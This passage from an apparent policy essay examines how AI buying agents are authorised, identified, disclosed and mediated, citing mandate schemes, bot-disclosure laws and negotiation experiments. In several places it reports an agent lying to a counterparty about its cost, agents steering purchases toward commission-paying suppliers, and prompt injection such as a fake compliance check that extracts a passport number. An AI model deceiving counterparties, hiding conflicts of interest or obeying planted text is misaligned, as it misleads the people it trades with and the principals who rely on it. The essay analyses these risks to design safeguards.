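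The card networks already register agents, but Birch pointed out that registration alone does not show what a principal approved. EMVCo says only that it "may consider" a common method of identifying agents, known as Know Your Agent, in future publications. AP2 leaves identification to the systems that handle the rest of the purchase, because its mandates are meant to constrain untrusted agents.

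In Europe, agents might rely on the digital identity wallets that EU governments are introducing. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, and the European project WE BUILD both see these wallets as a foundation for trust in agents, according to *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looking at the agents that organisations use for work such as software development and cybersecurity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project that would use commercially available technology. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would adapt existing login and permission standards, such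 as OAuth, and trace an agent's actions back to the person who delegated authority to it.

An identifier becomes harder to interpret when one agent delegates work to another. For example, the manufacturer's agent might ask a specialist agent to buy 400 of the 1,000 units for up to $95 each. AP2 does not yet cover such delegation. In Coetzee's proposal, each agent in the chain can only narrow the authority it received, so the specialist could not raise its limit to $96 or give another agent permission to buy 500 units.

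### Drafts, products and who controls them

No scheme for signed mandates was a finished industry standard in late 2026. Google and Mastercard have given their designs to the FIDO Alliance as starting points for its standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced the work on 28 April, and its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* page describes the specifications as still under development. The Alliance says members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its agent authentication group, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group.

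| Scheme | Who controls it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google created it, and standardisation continues at FIDO | Public version 0.2, with sample code that simulates the payment providers |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard maintains it, with outside contributions | Public draft 0.1 in April 2026, with sample code |
| Intent Intelligence | American Express | Published on 13 October 2026, with no live integrations at that point |
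| EMV framework for agent payments | EMVCo | Draft, open for comments until 30 September 2026 |
| NIST identity project | US government | Planned, following a concept paper in February 2026 |
| Coetzee's authorisation tokens | An individual author | Internet-Draft |

NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo (2026) still called the demonstration project "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk on 10 November.

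The tools in live use are simpler: payment credentials with spending limits, and the card networks' registration of agents. Visa and Mastercard have their own agent payment programmes. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that in September they were working with the payments company Ant International to make their protocols compatible. Until that work is finished, a supplier may have to support several kinds of proof or accept customers from only some of the schemes.

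### What a valid mandate leaves unchecked

An agent can stay within its mandate and still serve its principal badly. Suppose one supplier offers the components at $91, while another charges $97 and pays the agent's provider a 2% commission. If the agent chooses the second supplier, the provider earns $1,940 and the manufacturer pays an extra $6,000, even though every signature is genuine and the order is within every limit.

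AP2's designers acknowledge part of this problem. They assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and use the mandate to limit the damage. This is sensible security, but the limit may be loose. For the component order, the mandate guarantees only that the manufacturer will not pay more than $100,000, the price at which the manufacturer gains nothing from the deal.

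The checks also depend on keeping the agent's signing key out of the language model's reach. AP2 suggests having ordinary code check each order before signing it. If the model could use the key freely, planted text could make it sign a bad order within the limits, and the signature would look the same as any other.

A signed mandate can hurt the principal when the agent has misunderstood the task. A mandate for "one snowboard, up to $100" would have authorized the duplicate snowboard in Project Deal, and in a dispute the mandate would have been evidence that the principal had asked for it. AP2 requires the agent to restate the task as it understands it before the user signs for an unattended purchase, but this helps only if the user reads the restatement carefully.

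### Should identifiers be compulsory?

These schemes are voluntary, but a large shop or card network could make one a condition of doing business. The privacy objection is that a permanent identifier would let sellers combine their records. If suppliers learned that the manufacturer's agent had settled for $97, $98 and $97 elsewhere, the next supplier could open at $99, even if the mandate hid the agent's price ceiling. The same identifier could link an individual's pharmacy order to their dispute over rent.

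One answer is to give the agent a different identifier for each counterparty and let the issuer reveal the principal only in a dispute. With selective disclosure alone, shops could still match their records if the credential showed each of them the same ID. In one AP2 example, the buyer's credential reveals a credential ID, the card network and the last four digits of the card. Separate identifiers would prevent the matching, but the issuer would still know about every purchase, so there would have to be limits on what it could keep and whom it could tell.

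Another risk is that whoever runs the registry will decide who can trade. Amazon has already blocked Meta's agent from its shop, and a new developer might struggle to get onto the approved lists of thousands of sellers. Forkast News describes Google, Mastercard, Visa and Coinbase as incumbents that are writing the rules while legislators are busy with other matters. Anyone can use Mastercard's draft for free, but a small company would still have to get onto the approved lists.

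Sellers can reasonably reply that without identifiers, an agent they ban for placing false orders could return under a new name. But they may not need to approve each agent's developer. If a bank vouches for the manufacturer, the supplier can accept the manufacturer's signed mandate from any agent, and can refuse the manufacturer's orders if it abuses the system. This would be easier on small developers than a registry of approved agents, and a rule could require the credential only for binding orders, so that anyone could still browse or ask for a price anonymously. Banks would then have considerable power over who can buy through an agent, and a company that was refused a credential would need a way to appeal.

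## What must be disclosed, and to whom

A bank's credential would show the supplier who is responsible for an order. The supplier might also want to know whether it is dealing with software, which model the software runs on, who pays the company that provides it, and the most it can pay. Some of these facts would protect the supplier, while others would only help it to charge more. It also matters who receives them. The supplier could use the $100 ceiling to raise its price, but a reviewer needs that figure to check whether the agent obeyed its mandate.

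### What to tell the counterparty

A supplier's sales manager has good reason to want to know that the buyer is a machine. People read meaning into small things during a negotiation, and an excuse about moving house, like the one an agent invented in Project Deal, would mislead anyone who thought a person had written it. Disclosure can disadvantage the principal, because once an agent identifies itself, a seller can block it, as Amazon blocks Muse, or quote it a different price. It is better to address that risk by monitoring how sellers use the information than by letting agents pose as people.

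The name of the buyer behind an agent matters most just before a deal becomes binding, when the supplier needs to know who will pay and whom it could sue. Earlier in the talks, the name mainly helps the supplier guess what the buyer can afford. The buyer could ask for quotes anonymously and identify itself in time for a credit check.

The supplier has little legitimate reason to know which model the buyer's agent runs on. In Liu's tests, models differed widely in how often they followed planted instructions, so an attacker who knew the model could choose a trick likely to work on it. A supplier could also buy access to the same model and rehearse the negotiation until it found an approach that worked. The supplier might still guess the model from the agent's style, but the buyer doesn't have to make that easier.

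### Bot-disclosure laws expect a human reader

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems and gave providers of existing systems more time to mark AI-generated content, but did not postpone this duty.

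Article 50 protects natural persons, whether or not they are consumers, so it covers a sales manager at work. If only the supplier's agent reads the buyer's messages, there is no person to inform, and the duty to disclose, as worded, does not apply. But it could start to apply partway through if the manager took over from the supplier's agent at $91. The buyer's agent can avoid this problem by identifying itself as an AI from the start.

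California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead another person about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a purchase or sale. An agent that never mentions that it is software might not break this law. The law's definition of a person includes companies, so a supplier that negotiated only through software could try to argue that the company had been misled. It would struggle to prove this if none of its staff had believed they were dealing with a human.

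In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this if the customer clearly asks. The rule helps a shopper talking to a seller's chatbot, but not a seller approached by a shopper's agent.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) bases a similar duty on general consumer law. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses to disclose that customers are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions.

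Bot-disclosure laws would add little to a deal between two agents, because an A2A agent card already identifies the agent as software. The supplier's agent still needs to know whom the other agent represents and what it may agree to, but these laws don't require the other agent to disclose either.

### When agents know each other's limits

Secrecy about limits protects each side's bargaining position but can prevent good deals. If the manufacturer and the supplier both bluff too hard, they may walk away from a $20,000 surplus. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when they know more about each other. The researchers used ten models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. In the main tests, copies of one model played every role, each instructed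 to maximise its own gain.

The researchers built three kinds of market. In the trading game, two agents exchanged up to eight messages about swapping two resources they valued differently. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller had two, four or six messages to agree on the price of one item. In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price at the same time and could not revise it. A program then paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of the two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

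Each market ran with three levels of disclosure.

| Market | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading two resources | An agent's own values | Also which resource the other side prefers | Also the other side's exact values |
| Bargaining over one item | An agent's own limit | Also whether a price exists that would benefit both | Also the other side's exact limit |
| Double auction | An agent's own limit | Also how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost | Also everyone's exact limits |

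For trading and auctions, the researchers measured welfare, the agents' combined gains as a share of the maximum possible. In bargaining, any agreement produces the same total gain, so they scored how evenly the price divided it. For a buyer's limit *v*, a seller's limit *c* and a price *p*, the score is 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)², or zero if the agents fail to agree. On the component order, a price of $90 would score 1, $91 would score 0.99 and $99 would score 0.19.

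These are some of the results for coarse and full disclosure, with six messages allowed in the bargaining game.

| Market | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trading | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trading | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trading | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Bargaining | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
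| Bargaining | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Double auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Double auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Double auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Double auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full disclosure did the most damage in the auctions, where it reduced welfare for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. With Claude Opus 5.5, welfare fell from 94.6% when agents knew how the traders ranked to 64.1% when they knew the traders' exact limits. The program still paired the right buyers and sellers, but the bids no longer met the asking prices. Given exact figures, sellers asked for more above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below what the item was worth to them with nine of the ten. For example, a supplier that knows about the $100 ceiling might ask for $96 while a manufacturer that knows about the $80 floor bids $84, and they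 lose a deal worth $20 a unit to them.

In the trading game, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 found nearly all the possible gains with only a preference ranking, and exact values lowered their totals. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 missed good swaps with only the ranking and did better with exact values. Even for a model that benefited on average, exact values could lead to a worse deal. In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents that knew only each other's preference rankings swapped two units for two and achieved the maximum total. With exact values, one agent got two units for one, which was better for that agent but cut the total to 75% of the maximum.

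Bargaining gave the most mixed results. With four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93%, but the average score of those agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. The agent that moved first often took most of the surplus. When talks were limited to one offer and one answer, GPT-5.1 sellers who went first got 97% of the surplus with full disclosure and 69% with coarse disclosure. Longer talks reduced this advantage for most models. With six messages, full disclosure improved the overall score for seven of the ten models.

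Exact information also became more useful as the deals grew more complex. With ten resources to trade instead of two, full disclosure raised welfare for nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. A supply contract with many terms may be closer to this version than to haggling over one price. The component buyer could safely disclose that early payment would cost it only $500, because this helps the supplier find a better deal without revealing the buyer's $100 ceiling.

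Information can also help when only a neutral party has it. In 30 trading markets, Erdogan and colleagues had another copy of the agents' model act as mediator and propose a swap that maximised the total gain. Each agent could privately accept or refuse it. All four models tested came close to the maximum when the mediator had exact values, while agents negotiating directly did better with rankings than with exact values. The two arrangements had different instructions and rules, so the result is not purely an effect of who held the information.

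Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with one another. Full disclosure again reduced auction welfare for all six pairings, by 5 to 15 percentage points, so the effect does not depend on copies of one model trading with each other. But the auctions allowed only one bid, and a buyer that could revise an offer of $84 might still make the deal. The models also ran with low reasoning effort, and the study's error margins do not show how much a model's results would vary if it played the same market again.

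A bigger difference from real negotiations is that the disclosed figures came from the researchers and were therefore true. A real supplier would have to take the other side's word for its limit. In a bargaining test where the agents knew only their own limits, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told the buyer that 25 was below its cost, though it had calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private notes. The GPT-5.1 buyer concluded that the seller's cost was probably above 25, and the talks failed. A rule that made agents state their limits would invite more false claims like this one, and production costs are hard for an outsider to verify.

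For bargaining over a single price, the coarse level of disclosure looks like a sensible default. A neutral program could compare the two sides' limits once and tell both whether a deal is possible. It would have to refuse repeated queries with different figures, so that neither side could use them to work out the other's limit.

### When everyone can see the prices

Publishing the prices that buyers actually paid, instead of revealing limits, would help the manufacturer spot an expensive quote, but it may also raise prices. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began to publish the prices that individual firms charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to encourage competition. Within a year, average prices for those grades rose by 15% to 20%.

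Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) studied the episode in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* They found little support for the idea that an economic upturn or a shortage of capacity explained the increase, and concluded that publication had weakened competition among the producers. A secret discount can win a customer before rivals notice. When discounts are published, rivals can match them, so a producer that offers one gets a lower price and few extra sales.

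This case involved one product in one small country with few sellers, and we can't observe what would have happened without publication. Still, AI agents could make the same problem worse because they can read a published price and respond within seconds. If one of the ten component suppliers dropped its price to $88, the other nine could match it before the first had won an order, so the first would have little reason to offer the discount. Averages published after a delay would still give buyers a rough benchmark without letting suppliers see who had offered a discount last week.

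### What principals should know about their own agents

Project Deal suggested that a principal may not notice that its agent is weak, so the principal needs to know which model the agent uses. Because a model's name means little to most people, a provider could help more by publishing negotiation test results for the version in use and telling customers when that version changes.

The provider has more reason to hide who else pays it. In the earlier example, the agent chose a $97 supplier that paid the agent's provider a 2% commission. The manufacturer would have needed to know that this supplier was paying, how much, and that the agent had turned down an offer of $91. A notice that "we may receive commissions" would not have helped much.

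*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper, warns that an agent might not be a "faithful servant" and could steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. Its example is an agent that manages someone's shopping and household bills. The safeguards it suggests include training the agent to disclose its limitations, incentives and affiliations. Under the CMA's guidance, a deal-comparison service that uses an agent should similarly explain how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers. Companies that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, even if someone else built the agent.

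Meta launched Muse in the UK in November with fourteen British retail and travel companies, including Marks & Spencer, Currys and easyJet, according to Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026). Someone using Muse to buy a laptop would want to know whether Currys gets a better position than a shop outside the scheme, though the partnership does not prove that it does. In its statement on the launch, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must explain an agent's risks and limitations when people sign up and, during use, the effects of giving it more access or autonomy. Meta changed its terms after talking to the CMA, which is still reviewing how the product works in practice.

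The CMA's fellow regulators are also concerned about commissions. In October, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings the CMA together with the UK's financial, data protection and communications regulators, published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators ask businesses to consider how they will disclose any commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations. The firm also cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. Hidden commissions harm consumers during the comparison, which most of them already trust AI to do.

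Six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, have proposed more detailed voluntary principles. Providers would disclose that an agent is involved, whom it acts for, how it makes decisions and which options are sponsored, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). The banks also point out a conflict of interest, because an agent might favour products or payment methods that cost its provider less in tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of running a model. A provider could save money by letting the agent accept the first adequate offer.

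PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports banks' concern that some providers will favour payment methods with weaker safeguards. The concern may be justified, but banks would also lose business if agents switched to payment methods the banks do not provide.

The CMA's guidance and the European Law Institute's proposed rules for consumers' digital assistants protect consumers. The component manufacturer is a business, so it would probably have to write similar disclosure terms into its contract with the agent's provider.

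### A duty of loyalty

A provider that discloses a commission still has an incentive to earn it. A duty of loyalty would require the provider to put its customer's interests first. Liu takes this idea from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law on representatives. Under it, a human agent must be loyal to the principal (the person represented), stay within the authority granted, keep the principal's secrets, and be candid and diligent. The agent may not take a payment from the other side unless the principal consents after learning the relevant facts. Under a similar rule for AI, the provider could keep its 2% only if the manufacturer had knowingly agreed to it.

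Liu cites several proposals to design AI agents as fiduciaries, people legally required to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. Software cannot owe a legal duty, so the duty would have to fall on its provider. That duty is difficult to meet when one company provides the agents on both sides, as Meta would in a sale between two Muse users. Every extra dollar Meta obtained for the seller would come from the buyer, who is also its customer. Meta could keep the two agents' information separate and tell both users about the conflict of interest, but each would still depend on Meta to treat them fairly.

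Loyalty is also hard to measure. In Liu's benchmark, an agent counts as disloyal only if it accepts terms worse than the principal's limit, so the $97 purchase would pass. A better way to test for steering would be to give an agent the same offers twice, once with a commission attached to one of them and once without, and check whether its choice changes.

An agent can meet this duty without being open with the other side. The manufacturer's agent can keep its $100 ceiling secret and still be honest, as long as it doesn't claim that its ceiling is $85. Human negotiators often bluff about their limits, and a strict ban on bluffing would put an honest agent at a disadvantage against them. A false statement about the goods or about a competing offer is harder to excuse.

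### What a reviewer needs

A regulator or independent reviewer needs some facts that the two sides should not learn about each other. A reviewer trying to find out why the manufacturer paid $97 would want to see the manufacturer's mandate, its agent's instructions and model version, any commissions, and the offers the agent rejected. From the messages alone, the reviewer might conclude that $97 was the best price available.

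The agent's private notes can also help a reviewer. Someone who saw only the messages in Erdogan's bargaining test could not have known that the seller's claim about its cost was false. But a model's notes don't always reliably explain why it acted. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer 13 times in the main bargaining tests, and in 11 of those cases it had recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation.

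*The Future of Agentic AI*, a foresight paper by UK regulators, recommends auditable records and visible reasoning, according to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*. The regulators say the paper does not indicate current or future policy. Rules on how long companies must keep logs are separate from rules on who may read them.

A file containing both sides' limits would be valuable to either side. A reviewer who worked for several suppliers could also pass prices between them, repeating the Danish mistake in private. Reviewers therefore need their own confidentiality rules and should not publish details of individual deals.

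### Which disclosures the evidence favours

The table suggests a division for the component order.

| Fact | Supplier | Manufacturer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is artificial | From the first message | Already knows | Yes |
| Whom it serves | Before the deal binds | Already knows | Yes |
| Who pays its provider | If the same company provides the supplier's agent | Yes, with amounts | Yes |
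| Which model it uses | No | Yes, with test results | Yes, with version and instructions |
| Its limits | Only that the agreed price is within them | Sets them | Yes, in confidence |
| The transcript | The messages it sent and received | Yes, with the rejected offers | Yes, with the agent's notes, in confidence |

The evidence is strongest for keeping exact price limits from the counterparty. The tests by Liu and by Zhu and colleagues showed that a leaked limit can cost the side that reveals it. Erdogan and colleagues found that exact figures could prevent deals even when both sides had them. The Danish case supports similar caution about publishing individual firms' prices. The results on complex trades support letting agents share their priorities, but not requiring them to reveal their price limits.

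None of these researchers varied who paid an agent's provider, so the case for disclosing commissions rests on consumer law and the obvious incentive to steer customers. They also did not test whether principals would act on the information. A manufacturer that learns about the 2% commission may still accept the $97 order if checking the alternatives would take more time than it had planned for the purchase.

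## Human mediators, diplomats and coded arbiters

A neutral third party can use facts that the two sides should not learn about each other, as the AI mediator did in tests by Erdogan and colleagues. The third party can also be a person, who can suggest terms neither side had thought of, or a coded arbiter, which only applies fixed rules.

### A mediator between two agents

Mediators in human disputes often begin by meeting each side alone. They keep what each side tells them confidential unless that side lets them share it, and they use it to look for terms both sides could accept. Either side can refuse any terms the mediator proposes.

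Suppose the talks over the component order have stalled, with the buyer's agent offering $86 and the supplier's agent asking for $94. Both are bluffing, since any price between $80 and $100 would benefit both companies. The negotiation protocol could suspend the talks after three rounds without movement and call in a mediator the companies chose beforehand.

The mediator opens a private channel to each agent and asks for its mandate. The buyer's mandate shows the $100 ceiling, and the supplier's shows the $80 floor. The signatures prove only what each company told its agent, so a buyer that expected mediation could have signed a ceiling below its real limit. The mediator then asks about other terms and learns that paying a month early would cost the buyer $500 and save the supplier $2,000.

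She proposes $89 a unit with early payment, which would gain the buyer $10,500 and the supplier $11,000. Each agent answers privately, and she announces a deal only if both accept. An agent that refuses never learns whether the other side accepted, so it cannot treat $89 as a concession and push for more.

A language-model agent might mistake the mediator's proposal for an instruction. A counterparty could also pose as the mediator to learn an agent's limit, much as the fake compliance check in Liu's tests obtained a passport number. The agents' software should check the mediator's signature on every message and test a mediated deal against the mandate like any other. The mediator cannot raise a limit, so if the supplier really needs $102, only the buyer can decide whether to pay it.

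### When to call in a person

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) told their mediators to consider stepping in when a conversation turned hostile or reached deadlock, when the parties misunderstood each other, or when one party made impossible demands or asked for help.

Deadlock is probably the easiest of these for software to detect, because the offers stop changing. But deadlock is the right result when the two sides' limits do not overlap, and a mediator is then worth paying for only if other terms might make a deal possible.

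The size of the deal matters because mediators cost money. Three hours at $400 an hour would take $1,200 from the $20,000 surplus on the component order, which may be a reasonable price for saving the deal. The same fee would far exceed the $90 at stake in a hotel booking. An order's price can understate the stakes, though, because the failure of an inexpensive safety valve can cause an accident that costs far more than the valve.

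A person is also useful when the agents reach a question their mandates don't cover. Suppose the supplier has run out of the component and offers a newer version with a different connector. The buyer's agent has no authority to accept it, so one of the buyer's engineers has to decide whether it fits. A mediator could then help the companies agree on who pays for the adapters.

Software could decide when to call a human mediator in the same way that Hale and Gratch's AI mediator decided when to intervene. After each message, a small model rated the need for intervention from one to ten, and a score above seven prompted a larger model to write to the parties. The AI mediator intervened about seven times per dispute, so a company that wanted to call people only occasionally would need a much higher threshold.

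### What trials of mediation have found

No one appears to have published a trial of human mediators working between two AI agents. Hale and Gratch's system supplied two AI disputants as a fallback when a human mediator had waited ten minutes without a human seller to work with, but the researchers did not analyse those cases.

In the main trial, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, who said the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued over a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had written about each other. An AI mediator based on GPT-5 handled 55 of the disputes, human mediators handled 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most.

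The talks failed in 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58.0% with a human mediator and 54.2% with none. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance, so the trial does not show that either kind of mediator helped people reach agreement.

The AI mediator calmed the sellers. Negative emotion in their messages, scored from 0 to 1, fell from an average of 0.24 before it intervened to 0.18 afterwards, while human mediators had no significant effect. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides had different priorities, they seemed to gain more in total with the AI than with a human mediator, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

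The human mediators were crowd workers with brief written instructions, so these results are weak evidence of how professionals would perform. Calming people down probably matters less when both negotiators are software. Suggesting trade-offs could still help a lot, because two agents haggling over price may never ask about early payment.

Another trial did use professionals, but only for the private conversations before mediation begins. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for an imaginary dispute with roommates about chores, noise and guests. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes with either an AI system or a professional mediator. Both groups gained trust in their mediator and confidence in a good outcome. The AI system's estimates of what the students wanted had 36% less error than the mediators'.

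But the AI system was too agreeable. Nearly 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, against 19% of the mediators' messages. Students who used it tended to rate the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a person rated them less important. The AI may have encouraged students to hold more firmly to their positions. Bergen and Kraus later rewrote its instructions, which cut the rate to 17%. They measured only preparation, so nobody knows whether these conversations would have led to better agreements.

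Their system also writes a report for the human mediator who takes over, and this may be its most practical feature. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive conversations before the session in civil cases and 61% in family cases. Software could interview the manufacturer and the supplier overnight, so the mediator could start the next morning knowing that the supplier needs cash early.

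Other research replaces people altogether. *ProMediate* (2025) is a framework for evaluating AI mediators in negotiations with several parties, and *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) uses AI agents to simulate real disputes. Such simulations are an inexpensive way to compare mediation methods, but they can't show how well a person would understand two agents that exchange hundreds of messages an hour.

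### Diplomats and agreements between states

Governments have a stronger reason than companies to have people make the final decision, because a treaty can last for decades and may be hard to leave. Treaty practice already separates negotiating a text from agreeing to be bound by it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if someone concludes a treaty without authority to represent a state, that act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. A government could authorize an AI agent to draft a treaty but not to sign it, and the government's diplomats would then confirm or reject the draft.

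Secret instructions would protect a government less well. Under the same convention, a state generally cannot escape a treaty on the grounds that its representative ignored a specific limit on their authority, unless it told the other states about that limit beforehand. The convention was written with human representatives in mind, and this rule is untested for software. A government that wants to keep its agent's limits secret would be safer announcing at the start that nothing the agent accepts is binding.

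Diplomats would also need to check more than the limits. Suppose two countries share a river, and their agents negotiate how much water the upstream country's dam will release each month. The downstream country tells its agent to secure a certain volume per year. The agent gets it by accepting less water in winter, when a port needs the river to stay deep enough for ships. A diplomat who consulted the port would catch the mistake, but one who received 300 pages the night before a summit might not. Diplomats would do better to review the main trade-offs while the agents are still negotiating.

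The United States and China have accepted that humans should control some military decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

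China's account was more general. Xi called on the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work. These statements offer little guidance for AI-negotiated treaties because they concern the use of force and include no procedure for checking that a person made the decision.

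The communication channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 is a more practical precedent, because officials would use it when software had done something that neither government intended. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Two states whose agents negotiate with each other would need a similar channel, so that either state could quickly tell the other that its own agent had malfunctioned and that it was withdrawing the agent's latest offer.

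The announcement of the channel also shows why people should compare the final texts. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to AI throughout. The next talks are due "by November 2026" in the American text but "in November 2026" in the Chinese text, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American one. The difference did no harm here, but it could lead to a dispute in a treaty on water or tariffs.

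### Cognizant's coded arbiter

Cognizant's arbiter, the program behind its hotel-booking demonstration, needs no human judgement to set a price. In the main example, the agents of someone planning a Christmas trip to Santa Cruz can discuss options with travel companies' agents, but any prices quoted there are only for information. To get a binding offer, the buyer's side gives the arbiter a fixed mandate that includes a private price ceiling. Ordinary code on the seller's side submits a sealed bid with the seller's price floor. Cognizant does not allow the language models on either side to fill in these figures.

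The arbiter compares *U*, the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the seller's list price, with *S*, the seller's floor. If *S* is higher than *U*, the arbiter reports that no agreement is possible. Otherwise it chooses the price *p* that maximizes (*U* − *p*) × (*p* − *S*), the buyer's gain times the seller's gain. This product is small whenever either side gains very little, and it is largest at the midpoint, (*U* + *S*)/2. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution with equal bargaining weights.

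In Cognizant's example, the ceiling is $1,000, the floor is $910 and the list price is $1,050. The price is therefore ($1,000 + $910)/2 = $955, and each side gains $45. If the consumer approves the offer, the system places a hold on the money, confirms that the trip is available and issues a receipt.

The list price matters when the buyer's ceiling is high. With a ceiling of $1,200, a plain midpoint would be $1,055, which is more than the buyer would pay without negotiating. The cap lowers the price to $980. A seller could weaken this protection by raising its list price before the negotiation.

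The arbiter can compare several sellers, but it calculates each offer separately. If a second seller had a floor of $915 for an identical trip, the buyer would see offers of $955 and $957.50. If the sellers had to undercut each other openly, the price would probably fall to about $915, where the second seller would drop out. A buyer with several equally good sellers might therefore do better with an auction.

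Neither side sees the other's sealed figure, but Cognizant acknowledges that the final price can reveal information about it. When both sides have been honest, the seller can calculate the buyer's ceiling from the price. With a floor of $910 and a price of $955, for example, the ceiling is 2 × $955 − $910 = $1,000, and the seller can use that figure the next time they negotiate. If the ceiling is above the list price, however, the seller learns only that the buyer could have paid the list price.

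In its hotel demonstration, Cognizant restricts repeated negotiations over identical booking conditions to stop buyers from probing for the lowest price a seller will accept. A buyer might get around this by changing the dates slightly or using a second agent.

Cognizant has published the arbiter's code, which it describes as a minimum viable implementation. It has shown that the program can produce a deal and report when none exists, but it has not reported how companies or their agents behave when they use the program with real money.

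Another kind of rule-bound third party is a program that acts for the agents, which researchers also call a mediator. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. An agent could make its own move or let the program make it. The program might cooperate if every agent had handed over its move, and act selfishly otherwise. On a scale from 0 (everyone is selfish) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the average result rose from 0.07 without the program to 0.70 with it. Contracts, under which agents paid each other depending on their moves, raised it to 0.80.

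In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tried a similar program in a market where 18 agents bartered goods and could take the other side's goods without delivering their own. The program completed trades so that neither side could cheat. Over 200 rounds, as the researchers added more and more traders that always cheated, the honest agents gained 29% more than with communication alone. Contracts did slightly worse than communication alone. Agents rejected or ignored about 30% of the contracts they were offered, broke about a fifth of those that came due, and completed far fewer trades. Ng and Shen ran each version once with a single model, so the ranking could change in a repeat.

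Both studies suggest that agents will use a neutral program when it protects them from broken promises, but neither tests whether agents would tell such a program their true price limits.

### What happens when both sides bluff

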